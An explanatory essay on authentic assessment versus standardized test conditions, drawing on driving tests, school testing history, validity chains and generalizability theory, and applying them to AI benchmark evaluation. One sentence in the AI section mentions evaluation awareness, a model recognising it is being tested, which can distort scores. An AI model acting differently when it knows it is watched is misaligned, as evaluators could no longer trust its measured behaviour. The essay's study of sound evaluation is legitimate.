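# Authentic Assessment and Standardized Conditions: What Tests of People and of AI Systems Should Mirror

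## The dispute, and the steps from a test score to a decision

Authentic assessment tests people or systems on tasks and under conditions that resemble the real work the score is about. Standardized conditions are the same tasks, tools, time, instructions and scoring rules for everyone who takes the test. The two aims often conflict. Real work varies from day to day, so a test that copies it differs somewhat from person to person, while a test that holds everything fixed usually leaves out some of what makes the work hard. American educators have argued over this balance since the late 1980s, and people who evaluate AI systems now face the same problem.

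A driving test can be held on a closed course, where every driver meets the same bends and obstacles, or in traffic, where conditions vary from drive to drive. *Performance-Based Driving Evaluation of the Elderly Driver* (Odenheimer, 1994) compared the two on the same 30 licensed drivers, all over 60 and with a broad range of cognitive skills. Two researchers scored each drive independently from the back seat, and a driving instructor gave each driver an overall score against which the researchers' scores were compared. The researchers agreed with each other more on the closed course (a correlation of .84) than in traffic (.74). But their closed-course scores matched the instructor's much less well, with a correlation of .35, against .64 for their scores in traffic. Squaring these last two correlations shows that the closed-course scores account for about 12% of the variation in the instructor's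 scores, and the traffic scores for about 41%.

The sample of 30 drivers was small, and the standard of comparison was one professional's opinion rather than a record of later accidents. Still, Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues (2020) took the result as a sign that a closed course is not an adequate way to judge driving on the road in their review of 12 on-road tests, *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments*. They treat on-road testing as the gold standard for closeness to real driving, but concede that weather, road conditions and other road users make these tests hard to standardize. Six of the 12 tests begin on a closed course before the driver enters traffic.

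British motorcycle licensing requires both an off-road and an on-road test. According to the government's guidance, riders in the Module 1 off-road test perform set manoeuvres such as a slalom, a U-turn and an emergency stop, which on a motorcycle must be done at 31 mph or more. Those who pass take the Module 2 on-road test, which lasts about 40 minutes and follows an unpublished route through varied traffic. For about ten of those minutes, riders make their own decisions.

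### How the argument began

By 1990, 46 American states had mandatory testing programmes, up from 29 ten years earlier, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Testing in American Schools* (1992), a study for the US Congress. The study's history chapter, *Lessons From the Past*, traces standardized tests to the mid-19th century, when written papers began to replace oral examinations. In the 1980s, testing increased and legislators put more weight on the results.

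School reformers objected to ordinary tests. Grant Wiggins, a consultant on school reform, believes he coined the phrase "authentic assessment" while working with a network of reforming schools. In *What is “authentic assessment”?*, he traces its first use in a book to a 1988 pamphlet by his colleague Fred Newmann, and his own first use in print to an April 1989 article. His best-known statement of the idea, "A True Test", appeared in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan* in May 1989. It defined authentic tests as "representative challenges within a given discipline", wording he chose so that a problem in pure mathematics could qualify as well as a hands-on project. In *The Case for Authentic Assessment* (1990), Wiggins complained that ordinary tests rely on proxies, much like inferring driving ability from a written test.

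The reformers made progress for some years. *Looking Back*, a history of the period, records that in 1990 a national commission called for replacing multiple-choice tests with performance assessments, in which students produce an answer or a piece of work. Kentucky and Vermont used portfolios of student work in their state programmes, and Maryland and Connecticut included performance tasks in their end-of-year tests. Education Week (2015) reported that nearly all of these programmes ended early in this century, after the No Child Left Behind Act required every state to test reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8. Performance tasks need human scorers, and states struggled to pay for them on that scale. In 1990 Wiggins had put the cost of scoring at about $2 per student, compared with one cent for multiple choice. Cost therefore did much to decide which tests states used, and the question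 of which kind gave better information stayed open.

The two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most participants agreed that different kinds of test can complement one another, and that nobody should use a test for a purpose for which it has not been validated. It also pointed out that any format can be standardized, including essays, oral examinations and portfolios. Wiggins himself wanted uniform criteria for scoring varied work. The useful question is therefore which conditions a tester should fix and which should vary as they do in real life.

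### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is the ability or tendency that a test-maker wants to measure, such as ability in science or safe driving. An examiner cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from a sample of behaviour.

Reliability is the consistency of scores. A reliable test would give a student nearly the same result tomorrow, with other questions of the same kind, or with a different marker. A related property is comparability, which means that scores have the same meaning for different people and at different times. A school that wants to know whether this year's pupils did better than last year's needs comparability above all.

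Validity is harder to define. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes two positions. On the first, validity is a property of the test, which is valid if, for example, the construct causes the scores. On the second, validity is a property of how the scores are interpreted or used. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this second view, and the paper adopts it. It suits this dispute better because it explains how the same test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A rider's score on a slalom between cones is fairly good evidence of how they handle a motorcycle at low speed, but little evidence of whether they will judge a gap at a busy junction, however closely two examiners agree on the score.

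### The eight links

If validity belongs to a conclusion, checking it means going through the steps that lead to that conclusion. *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) divides the path from a test to its consequences into eight links and lists ways each can fail. One of its examples is a multiple-choice examination used to report students' overall achievement at the end of a science course. Suppose a student answers 41 of 50 questions correctly.

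1. Administration: the student sits the examination. The 41 may mislead if she did not care about the result, panicked, misread the instructions, or had help that others lacked.
2. Scoring: a machine compares her answers with a key. Here only an error in the key can do harm. With essays or practical work, markers may disagree, or may reward what is easy to mark.
3. Aggregation: the machine adds up the marks. A total makes sense only if the parts belong together, and science is a broad subject. Crooks and colleagues cite a study that had students test the absorbency of paper towels, find the conditions that sow bugs prefer and identify electrical components hidden in boxes. Performance on one task was only weakly related to performance on the others.
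4. Generalization: the school infers from these 50 questions, on this day, how the student would do on average across the assessed domain, which is all the tasks and conditions from which the test could have drawn. Too few questions make this inference shaky.
5. Extrapolation: the school infers from the assessed domain to the target domain, which is all the real tasks and conditions that the conclusion is about. If the course was meant to teach students to plan an experiment and the paper contains no experiments, this step carries a heavy load.
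6. Evaluation: someone puts the result into words. To write that the student did very well in the examination is a modest claim. To write that she is "good at science" is to ascribe a construct to her, and that needs more evidence.
7. Decision: the school acts, for example by admitting her to an advanced course because she scored above 40.
8. Impact: the decision and the examination itself have effects on the student, on her classmates and on what teachers choose to teach next year.

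How much each link matters depends on the assessment. For this examination, Crooks and colleagues expect little trouble from scoring but a good deal from aggregation, generalization and extrapolation. They consider the extrapolation suspect from the start because answering multiple-choice questions is so unlike most of what a science course sets out to teach. A teacher's comments on a single piece of homework would hardly depend on those three links.

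The main principle of Crooks and colleagues is that the weakest link limits the validity of the whole, so improving a strong link gains nothing while a weaker one stays as it is. They see a constant temptation to keep working on reliability anyway, because it has formulas and indices, whereas extrapolation mostly requires judgement. They hold that some reliability is necessary, and that it limits how valid a conclusion can be but does not guarantee validity.

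### Where the two sides meet in the chain

Crooks and colleagues list conditions of assessment that are "too variable" as a threat to generalization. If one class has an hour and another has 40 minutes, or if one supervisor explains the questions and another stays silent, a student's score depends partly on which class or supervisor she had. Keeping those conditions the same makes the score more dependable. They also list conditions that are "too constrained" as a threat to extrapolation. A strict time limit can change who does well, and the real task may have no such limit. People who argue for standardized conditions are mainly worried about generalization, the fourth link, while people who argue for authentic assessment are mainly worried about extrapolation, the fifth.

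A little algebra shows why effort on one does not repair the other. Call the observed score X, the student's average over the whole assessed domain A, and her average over the whole target domain T. The error in reading X as a measure of T then splits in two:

X − T = (X − A) + (A − T)

The gap X − A is the generalization error. It arises because the test uses only one of many possible sets of questions and conditions, and it tends to shrink as the number of questions grows. The gap A − T is the extrapolation error. It arises because the test leaves out whole categories of task or condition, so it would be as large with 5,000 multiple-choice questions as with 50. Tighter conditions usually reduce the generalization error, partly by narrowing the assessed domain, but this narrowing may increase the extrapolation error. Kane set out this trade-off formally in 1982.

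This tendency has exceptions. In the driving study, control improved agreement between raters, which is part of the scoring link. But internal consistency, the degree to which the parts of a test rank people alike, was higher in traffic (.89) than on the closed course (.78).

### The same chain for an AI system

An AI evaluation passes through the same eight links. It tests a model, a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces a response. The model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Administration covers the instructions, the harness, the time allowed and the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation, like low motivation in a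 student, produces a score that understates ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used, can also affect this link. A program, a person or another model then scores the responses, and testers aggregate the scores by averaging them. Generalization extends the result from the benchmark's tasks to others that the same procedure could have produced, and extrapolation extends it further to the tasks that users bring, perhaps with a different harness. The evaluation link turns a percentage into a phrase such as "can do legal research". The decision may depend on a safety threshold, a level of measured capability or misbehaviour at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as stronger safeguards before release. Impact includes the effects on users and on developers, who may start to build models for the benchmark.

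Machine learning has good theory for one of these links, the generalization from test cases to new cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat benchmarks as measuring instruments comparable to psychological tests. The score is the average error over n test cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to case i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a sound estimate of the model's expected error on new cases under three conditions: the developers did not train the model on the test cases, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A claim about cases from elsewhere, such as a claim about image recognition in general based on one collection of photographs, needs further assumptions and a separate argument for them.

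Different organisations often produce the evidence for different links in an AI evaluation, and the links may not connect. School examinations rarely have this problem to the same degree. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a common line of reasoning that goes from a base model's benchmark score to the output of a product built on that model, then to the work after a human has reviewed it, and finally to the consequences for clients. Suppose that a developer shows that the model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and that a law firm shows that its lawyers produce sound memos with the finished product. Both findings can be correct without the first supporting the second, because they concern different objects under different conditions. The weakest-link principle assumes that the links form a chain, and Reynolds argues that someone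 has to check this too. He gives a real case in which nobody had checked in time. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Crooks and colleagues advise test designers to work through the links in reverse, starting with the decision the score will inform. For AI systems, two uses of scores matter most here, and they require different things of a test.

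One purpose of testing is to predict how a model will behave once ordinary users have it. The target domain is everyday use, and the quantity of interest is typical performance, meaning what a person or system ordinarily does. Any error in extrapolating from the test to everyday use becomes an error in the forecast. Deployment simulation can reduce this error by replaying past real conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release.

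The other use is setting a safety threshold and deciding whether a model has reached it. When the threshold concerns a dangerous capability, the test should measure maximum performance, which is what a person or system does when trying its best, usually knowing that it is being tested. Everyday use is then a poor guide, since most users never attempt the dangerous task. Comparability also matters more, because the threshold has to mean the same thing for this year's model and next year's. Crooks and colleagues make a distinction about cut-off scores that applies here as well. If a college has a fixed number of places, a cut-off only rations them, and scores only need to correlate well with later success. If places are unlimited, the college must also estimate how many students it will admit who then fail, and how many it will turn away who would have succeeded. A safety threshold is of the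 second type. Any number of models may fall on either side of it, so whoever sets it must estimate how often it will let a dangerous model through and how often it will hold back a harmless one.

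## The argument that a test should reproduce real work

The case for authentic assessment begins at the extrapolation link. If a test is unlike the real work, the examiner would do better to watch the work itself. Wiggins accordingly defined authentic assessment as looking directly at how students perform on worthwhile intellectual tasks. For example, a school that wants to know whether its students can revise a story until it works for a reader should have them revise a story.

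The idea that a test should reproduce real work is older than the phrase "authentic assessment". Linn, Baker and Dunbar, in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (1991), find it in the work of E. F. Lindquist, who designed some of America's most widely used standardized tests. In 1951 Lindquist advised test-makers to make the parts of a test as much like the real performance as efficiency, comparability, economy and expediency would permit. The later dispute was largely about how far a test could depart from the real performance for those four reasons.

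### The conditions Wiggins wanted

Many of Wiggins's proposals concern the conditions of a test rather than its subject matter. He complained that ordinary tests, even those with open-ended questions, rarely give students enough chance to plan, revise and justify their answers. In a 1989 list of criteria, he ruled out "unrealistic and arbitrary time constraints" and preferred a series of assessments, like a season of games, to a single sitting. Unlike most examinations, his tests would let students use their own research, collaborate to some extent, and get prompting if they need it, provided that the score reflects the prompting.

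Wiggins wanted students to know the tasks in advance. Professionals usually know what is coming, whether it is a report, a recital or a legal case. Secret questions prevent students from rehearsing, and he thought examiners could hold everyone to a higher standard if everyone knew the challenge.

He would hold constant the criteria that human judges use to score the work. To people who distrusted such judges, he pointed out that two dozen states already used them to score writing, and achieved adequate reliability with model papers, trained readers and blind marking. New York's Regents examinations for high-school students had always included essay questions, which were scored locally and audited by the state. He added that conventional tests also depend on judgement, in choosing questions and setting pass marks, and that the public seldom sees this judgement.

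Wiggins counts abstract work as real work. His favourite high-school mathematics task starts from Pythagoras's theorem that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle have the same total area as the square on the longest side. Students investigate whether the figures have to be squares, beginning with rhombuses. A rhombus with side s and angle θ has area s² sin θ. If all three rhombuses have the same angle, the equation becomes a² sin θ + b² sin θ = c² sin θ. The sines cancel, so the theorem still holds. If the angles differ, it generally fails. Students who get this far have found a more general theorem and the condition it depends on, using only pencil and paper.

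The comparison with professional work is looser in mathematics than in a trade. Palm (2008), in *Performance Assessment and Authentic Assessment*, points out that a vocational subject has well-defined performances that an examiner can observe fairly directly. Mathematicians and students may use the same problem-solving techniques, but they solve very different problems. No single performance amounts to understanding a mathematical concept, so the examiner has to infer that understanding from indicators.

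### Better measurement, better prediction, better teaching

Wiggins argues that realistic tests measure ability better, predict later performance better, and improve teaching, but does not clearly separate these claims. A test could do any one of these things without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Wiggins builds the claim about measurement into his definition, since looking directly at the work seems bound to reveal more than a proxy would. He gives the least support to the claim about prediction. He says that a test's validity should depend partly on whether it simulates the tests of ability that people meet in real life. But a designer who can see that resemblance by inspecting the test still needs later outcomes to know whether it predicts anything. Wiggins also grants that multiple-choice tests can be valid predictors of academic performance.

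Teaching mattered most to him. He argued that the form of conventional tests harms learning, whatever their content. Students come to believe that learning is cramming, and teachers come to see tests as a nuisance unrelated to their aims. He even said that evidence for the technical validity of standardized tests should not be the issue in the debate.

This priority explains why Wiggins did not reject conventional tests. He wrote that the debate is not "either-or", because different purposes call for different instruments. He thought conventional testing "probably adequate" if the aim is merely to monitor performance, and insisted on exemplary tasks only where the aim is to improve it. On his account, a government that only wants to know whether reading standards are rising could keep its conventional tests. Where a state wanted realistic tasks but could not afford them for everyone, he recommended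 sampling, for example by giving each student one writing prompt out of many.

### How a test steers teaching

In 1989, John Frederiksen and Allan Collins supplied much of the theory behind the claim about teaching. They treated a test as part of a school system that adapts to it. Teachers and students change what they do to raise scores, so working to raise scores on a good test also builds the skill. Linn and colleagues discuss three properties that Frederiksen and Collins wanted in a test. Directness means students must use the skill itself, for instance by writing rather than answering questions about grammar. Transparency means students understand how judges will assess their work. Scope means the test covers the whole subject.

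Linn and colleagues repeat a story from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld that shows why scope matters. A geometry teacher in New York had won recognition for superior teaching because his students did so well on the Regents geometry exam. Only twelve proofs could appear on the exam, and he had his students memorize all of them. Writing out a proof is an open-ended task, and the students knew the challenge in advance, as Wiggins wanted, but their scores mostly reflected memory.

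A more imaginative question can also stop being informative. One from California's state testing programme concerns James, who knows that half the students at his school get into the nearby public university and half into the local private college. He adds these up to 100% and concludes that he is sure of a place. Students must explain why he may be wrong (the same students may get into both). A good answer is informative the first time the question is used. But if the state held teachers accountable for the results, Linn and colleagues warn, students could memorize highly rated solutions to this and similar questions. They also worry that writing tests might lead classes to spend their time on a formula for 20-minute essays.

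Linn and colleagues were sympathetic to the new tests but observed that few advocates had said how to evaluate them. They proposed eight criteria: consequences for teaching and learning, fairness, transfer to other tasks, the complexity of the thinking students actually do, content quality, content coverage, meaningfulness to students and teachers, and cost.

Test results gave reformers little reason to expect that realistic tasks would narrow the gaps between groups. In the 1988 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of student achievement, White students' average in reading, where most questions were multiple-choice, exceeded Black students' by .70, .65 and .67 standard deviations at grades 4, 8 and 12. In writing, where students wrote essays, the differences were .72, .68 and .62. The difference in passing rates between White and minority candidates also did not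 shrink when California added a performance section to its bar examination in 1984. Such gaps may reflect unequal schooling, so they do not prove that a test is unfair.

Linn and colleagues made the same demands of conventional tests. A multiple-choice test may predict well when little depends on the result but mislead once a lot does, because people start to aim for a high score instead of the ability it is meant to indicate. The same happens to AI benchmarks once developers build models for them. A more realistic benchmark also has this problem, unless its tasks vary enough that training for them means acquiring the ability.

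A test's good effects on teaching do not show that it measures what it should. Applied linguists call the influence of a test on teachers and learners "washback". Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, advises against using washback to establish validity, because too many uncontrolled variables affect what happens in a classroom. An excellent teacher may get good results in spite of a bad test. He recommends examining authenticity and directness, the properties that are supposed to produce the benefit.

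### What "authentic" and "direct" promise

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test-maker Educational Testing Service, describes two ways scores can misrepresent a construct. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out something important, as when a science examination includes no experiments. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the construct. He holds that both affect every assessment.

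The irrelevant influences can raise or lower scores. Heavy reading demands in a history test create irrelevant difficulty, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge of history deserves. Irrelevant easiness arises when a question contains accidental clues, or when some people already know the material. In Messick's example, a musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exercise will do well without showing any skill at sight-reading.

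In symbols, let C be a student's level on the construct and M the contribution of whatever the test misses. Let I be the effect of irrelevant influences and E chance error. The score is then X = C − M + I + E, which gives

X − C = I − M + E

As with the extrapolation error, lengthening the test does not reduce I or M. I and M can also offset each other, so a student may get about the right score for the wrong reasons.

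Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, applied this analysis to the reformers' vocabulary. People who call a test authentic promise that it leaves out nothing important (M is small), and people who call it direct promise that nothing irrelevant gets in (I is small). Messick regarded both as promissory claims, meaning that whoever makes them must still provide evidence.

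Either promise can fail even in a test that looks realistic. Long tasks take so much time that a test can include only a few, so it may examine one part of a subject in depth and leave out most of the rest. Realistic settings also contain many clues. Messick quotes Wiggins's own observation that contextual clues make a complex context manageable, and replies that it matters whether those clues belong to the construct. In a simulated hospital ward, for instance, a student nurse who has worked on a similar ward will know where to find things, and this may raise her score for clinical judgement.

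Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the conclusion to be drawn from the score. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. Similarly, if an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, Messick accepts that the test's reading demands are relevant.

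A realistic test may predict performance well and still be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI coding agent fails a task because the instructions were vague and a tool crashed. The failure is weak evidence of the agent's programming ability, but it helps predict how the agent will perform for real users if they also give vague instructions and their tools also crash.

### A performance, or a sign of something wider

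Examiners sometimes care about a performance for its own sake. Diving judges, for example, score the dive they have just seen, whether or not the diver could repeat it. But Messick (1994) notes in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* that a performance is more often a means of assessing knowledge, skill or some other attribute. A school that reads a student's essay usually wants to know how well she writes in general, including in essays she hasn't written yet.

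The two purposes lead to different ways of designing a test. In what Messick calls task-driven assessment, the designer begins with a worthwhile performance and works out how to judge it. In construct-driven assessment, the designer begins with the ability and looks for tasks that would reveal it. The second approach gives the designer a basis for choosing tasks and deciding which features of the work should earn marks.

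This distinction settles much of the argument about secret questions. Wiggins is right that a musician can rehearse for a recital without making it less valid, because the audience has come to hear those pieces, but rehearsing the pieces for a sight-reading test would make it invalid. The New York geometry students had rehearsed twelve proofs, and the examiners took their performance as evidence that they could prove theorems in general.

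AI evaluations need the same care. If a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database and then checks the records, the result matters in itself. But a developer who reports that success as evidence of general skill in software engineering needs to show that the agent would also succeed with other databases and on other jobs.

### Five ways to resemble real work

A test may copy one feature of a job and ignore the rest, so it helps to consider the realism of each feature separately. *A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment* (Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, 2004) does this for professional education. It compares the test with a "criterion situation", a real-life situation that students could face in an internship or a later job, and treats authenticity as a matter of degree on each of five dimensions. The last column of the table below adds a counterpart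 for AI systems.

| Dimension | What should resemble the real situation | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The mix of knowledge, skills and attitudes, the complexity, and the freedom to choose an approach | The request, including any vagueness or missing information |
| Physical setting | The place, the tools and information to hand, and the time available | The harness, the files and websites within reach, and limits on time or computing |
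| Social setting | Working alone or with others, as the job requires | Users who answer questions or change their minds, and other AI agents |
| Product | The thing that a professional would have to produce or do | A finished piece of work rather than a short answer |
| Criteria | The standards that people apply in the profession | What a client or colleague would accept |

Gulikers and colleagues give the example of a soldier who has to find the fault in a broken-down jeep. An examiner can set this task in a clean garage with every tool available. The task is real, but the soldier may later have to do it in a war zone, in bad weather, with less space and equipment. His result in the garage may not show how well he would cope there.

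Gulikers and colleagues argue that a realistic task can be easy or tightly constrained. Many real problems are messy, but some are simple and have one correct answer, and employers often impose both the assignment and the procedure. Professional work may stretch over days or require a split-second reaction, so a generous time limit can be as unrealistic as a short one. Gulikers and colleagues also disagree with writers who treat collaboration as a mark of authenticity. They think a test should involve teamwork only if people do the real task in teams. They allow the criterion situation to be a simplified version of the job for beginners, who might be overwhelmed by its full complexity.

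They asked 28 students and 11 teachers at a nursing college which dimensions of the framework mattered most. Participants compared the dimensions in pairs, and each of five groups produced a ranking from 1 (most important) to 5. The ranks summed across the groups were 8 for the task, 11 for the product, 12 for the criteria, 21 for the physical setting and 23 for the social setting. Students and teachers agreed that most nursing is collaborative, but they still wanted individual tests, knowingly giving up realism so that each score could be attributed to one person. The teachers explained that they did not know how to assess students together and had to be sure that each one was competent.

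The same participants then read descriptions of four assessments. One was realistic in every respect, and the others each had one unrealistic feature: the task, the physical setting or the product. Nearly every group ranked the fully realistic assessment first, but the one with the unrealistic task usually came second, even though participants had just called the task so important. Gulikers and colleagues suspect that this assessment looked familiar because it resembled the college's existing tests. Teachers objected most to an unrealistic setting, and second-year students to an unrealistic product. Some second-year students also wanted clearer assignments with only one possible answer, which would make the test less like nursing.

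The study was small and recorded opinions about authenticity, so it cannot show which dimensions make scores more accurate. Gulikers and colleagues expect that greater authenticity will usually improve prediction because the test is more like the job. They still see a use for objective tests in high-stakes decisions about individual achievement, when the aim is not to predict professional competence. They leave open whether a simulation at school would work as well as a real ward if the task, product and criteria were realistic.

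### The quarrel over the word

In 1997 the educational psychologist James Terwilliger attacked the term "authentic assessment" in the journal *Educational Researcher*. He complained that the word "authentic" implies that these assessments are better than other tests, that their advocates rarely offered data to support their claims, and that the idea as they usually conceived it devalues knowledge and basic skills. He suggested that scholars stop using the term for classroom assessment. Wiggins and Newmann replied in the same journal the following year.

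Wiggins replied that "authentic" refers to the realism of a task's situation or context. In that sense the word only describes a test, and whether the test is valid is a separate question. Newmann instead required work to have meaning or value beyond success in school, and he added two criteria about disciplined inquiry that have nothing to do with realism. Two leading advocates therefore used the word in different senses, and Wiggins's own sense of "realism" was rather loose, since he insisted that pure mathematics can qualify. Palm cites the exchange as evidence that unclear definitions cause misunderstanding even among experienced researchers. He found "performance assessment" no clearer, because the Office of Technology Assessment used it to include filling in a blank and one definition even allowed multiple-choice tests. Terwilliger had the stronger argument on this point, but his remedy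 was harsher than necessary. An advocate could keep the word and state which real work the test resembles, and in what respects.

Terwilliger was also right that evidence was lacking. Wiggins had reported in 1990 that the teaching of writing and science improved significantly in places in California and New York where teachers helped score the new tests, but he gave no figures. Linn and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence six years before Terwilliger wrote. Without it, the claims for authentic tests remain unproven, but its absence does not show that conventional tests do any better.

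Terwilliger's complaint about basic skills is fair as a criticism of the movement's language but weaker against Wiggins's considered view. In New Learning Online's *Darling Hammond et al. on Authentic Assessment*, a summary of Wiggins's 1989 criteria sets real writing against spelling tests, and experiments against "memorizing disconnected facts about science". A teacher could easily conclude that facts and spelling do not matter. Wiggins addressed the point years later, when a sceptical mathematics teacher argued that novices lack the knowledge to work as experts do, and that knowing multiplication tables by heart frees the mind for harder problems. Wiggins agreed that students need practice and that learners need not imitate experts. He saw a place for separate questions on single skills, which he compared to drills in sport, but objected to mathematics classes that consist entirely of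 drills and never let students play the game.

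## The argument for controlled conditions, and what control costs

Wiggins wanted students to use their own research, work without arbitrary time limits and get prompting when they needed it. Each of these freedoms adds another possible explanation for a good result. A student may produce a polished essay because she writes well, or because she had two weeks when her classmates had one evening. Standardized conditions rule out such explanations in advance.

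### One argument for every test-taker

*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) proposes treating a test as an argument from evidence, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In its example, Sue has written an essay that uses three incidents to illustrate Hamlet's indecisiveness. The essay is the data, and her teacher's claim is that Sue can use specific details to describe a fictional character. The warrant, Toulmin's term for the general belief that connects the two, is that students who know how to use a writing technique will use it when an assignment calls for it. The teacher has some backing for this belief because, in recent school terms, students' essays have matched the understanding they showed in long interviews. But Sue's essay closely resembles the character description in a commercial study guide. If she copied it, her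 essay no longer supports the claim, however good it is.

A teacher who knows Sue can settle the matter by talking to her, but a state with 100,000 students to test cannot. Courts build a new argument for each case, and Mislevy and colleagues use the O. J. Simpson murder case to show how expensive this can be. Each side spent millions of dollars, and the work took more than a year. When people will need the same kind of evidence for the same purpose many times, settling the procedure in advance is cheaper. Investigators who collect blood at a crime scene follow a fixed protocol, which prevents contamination and records what happens to each sample. By saying they followed it, they let others know which problems they have dealt with.

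Standardized testing saves effort in the same way. The designers work out one argument, test it with the necessary studies, and apply it to every student. If the argument is sound, it supports each new result, so the work of checking does not grow with the number of students.

The common argument will still fail for some people, so Mislevy and colleagues also make testers responsible for detecting students whose scores look normal but do not support the normal conclusion. For example, a student who has hardly used a computer may fail an interactive physics problem for reasons unrelated to physics. These students need extra evidence or a different argument, often at greater expense. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, a model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form the scoring program cannot read.

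### Open-ended work under a common argument

Mislevy and colleagues stress that testers need to standardize the argument, not necessarily the work. Their example is the portfolio in Studio Art, an Advanced Placement course, which lets American high-school students do college-level work. Students choose their media, themes and styles almost without restriction. The programme fixes what they must assemble, which qualities the work should show and how raters will judge it. A low mark therefore cannot be blamed on unclear standards in one of the hundreds of classrooms that offer the course. Students also learn what good work in the field looks like.

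This is close to what Wiggins wanted when he asked for uniform criteria for varied work. But a portfolio doesn't rule out some other explanations for the result, especially about who did the work. Davey, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) note in *Psychometric Considerations for the Next Generation of Performance Assessment* that when students complete tasks in class as part of a large testing programme, teachers and others may help, so the examiner cannot be sure whose performance the score describes. They consider authorship particularly hard to establish for portfolios and projects.

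Free choice also makes scoring harder. Two raters usually agree closely when every student does the same task and the scoring rules are clear. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) reports that agreement tends to be lower when students pick their own topics or hand in unique products, most clearly with portfolios.

Control also makes realistic tasks harder to write. A teacher can explain an ambiguous instruction during an ordinary lesson, but explaining it to one student during a standardized test would give that student an advantage over the others, so the task has to be clear without explanation. Davey and colleagues think this requirement is especially hard to meet for long performance tasks.

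### Comparability and fairness

Reliability and comparability both concern how a student would have scored on a different version of the test. Mislevy and colleagues distinguish them by whether the versions are interchangeable. If neither student nor examiner has reason to prefer one version, a difference between the scores is ordinary measurement error, which is a matter of reliability. If the scores are expected to differ systematically, perhaps because one version is on paper and the other on a computer, the difference is a matter of comparability. The tester must work out how each version relates to the construct and adjust for the difference.

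Standardized conditions save developers from having to adjust for differences between tests. A developer who gives a new model more time than last year's model had must either retest the old model with the extra time or estimate how much that time affected the new model's score. Keeping the same limit makes this unnecessary, but the limit may become less like real use over time.

Fairness is another reason for control. According to the *Code of Fair Testing Practices* (2025) from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, careful standardization gives all test-takers "a comparable opportunity" to show what they know.

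Identical conditions can also be unfair. According to Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, the 2014 edition of the American testing profession's standards defines a fair test as one that measures the same construct in everyone and produces scores that mean the same thing. A mathematics test with heavy reading demands can fail this definition even if everyone takes it in the same room for the same length of time. Crooks and colleagues give the example of a student whom teachers call poor at mathematics, but who could do the tasks if someone presented them orally or in another language. Reading the questions aloud to this student makes the conditions less uniform but may make the scores more comparable. Mislevy and colleagues accept such accommodations if the tester takes responsibility for showing that the results are comparable.

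Control is easier to defend when a condition affects everyone equally than when it helps some people and hinders others. Testers can use generalizability theory to measure both effects.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory divides an observed score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in full in 1972, divides that error by source. A tester can then see whether the error in students' scores comes more from which tasks they happened to get, who marked them or something else.

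Brennan explains the method with data from a voluntary science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Students moved through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. At one they determined which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested samples of lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4.

Imagine that each student could do every task that might have appeared in this assessment, and that every suitable rater marked every answer. A student's average over all those marks is her universe score, which is the quantity A in the earlier division of error into generalization and extrapolation. The score that an actual student gets on one task from one rater is then a sum:

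score = overall average + person + task + rater + person×task + person×rater + task×rater + remainder

The person effect is the difference between the student's universe score and the overall average. The task effect is how easy or hard a task is for students in general, and the rater effect is how generous a rater is. An interaction is the effect of a particular combination, such as one student on one task, beyond these separate effects. If a student is good at science and the lake-water task is easy, but she does badly on it, the shortfall is part of the person-by-task interaction. The remainder includes the three-way interaction and every other source of variation.

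Each effect differs from case to case, and its variance, called a variance component, measures how much. For the California data, Brennan reports the components in the table below. The last column gives each one as a share of their total, 1.036.

| Source of variation | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | .298 | 29% |
| Task | .092 | 9% |
| Rater | .003 | less than 1% |
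| Person by task | .493 | 48% |
| Person by rater | .000 | 0% |
| Task by rater | .002 | less than 1% |
| Remainder | .148 | 14% |

The students differed more in which tasks suited them than in their general level in science. But the raters ranked the students in almost the same order.

A school that wants to rank students need not worry about the difficulty of the tasks, provided that everyone does the same ones, since a hard task lowers all the scores together. Only the components that involve persons can change the order. Write V(p) for the person variance, V(pt) and V(pr) for its interactions with tasks and raters, and V(e) for the remainder. With n tasks and m raters, the generalizability coefficient is

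G = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pt)/n + V(pr)/m + V(e)/(nm)]

It runs from 0 to 1 and also equals the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. Testers conventionally aim for at least 0.80.

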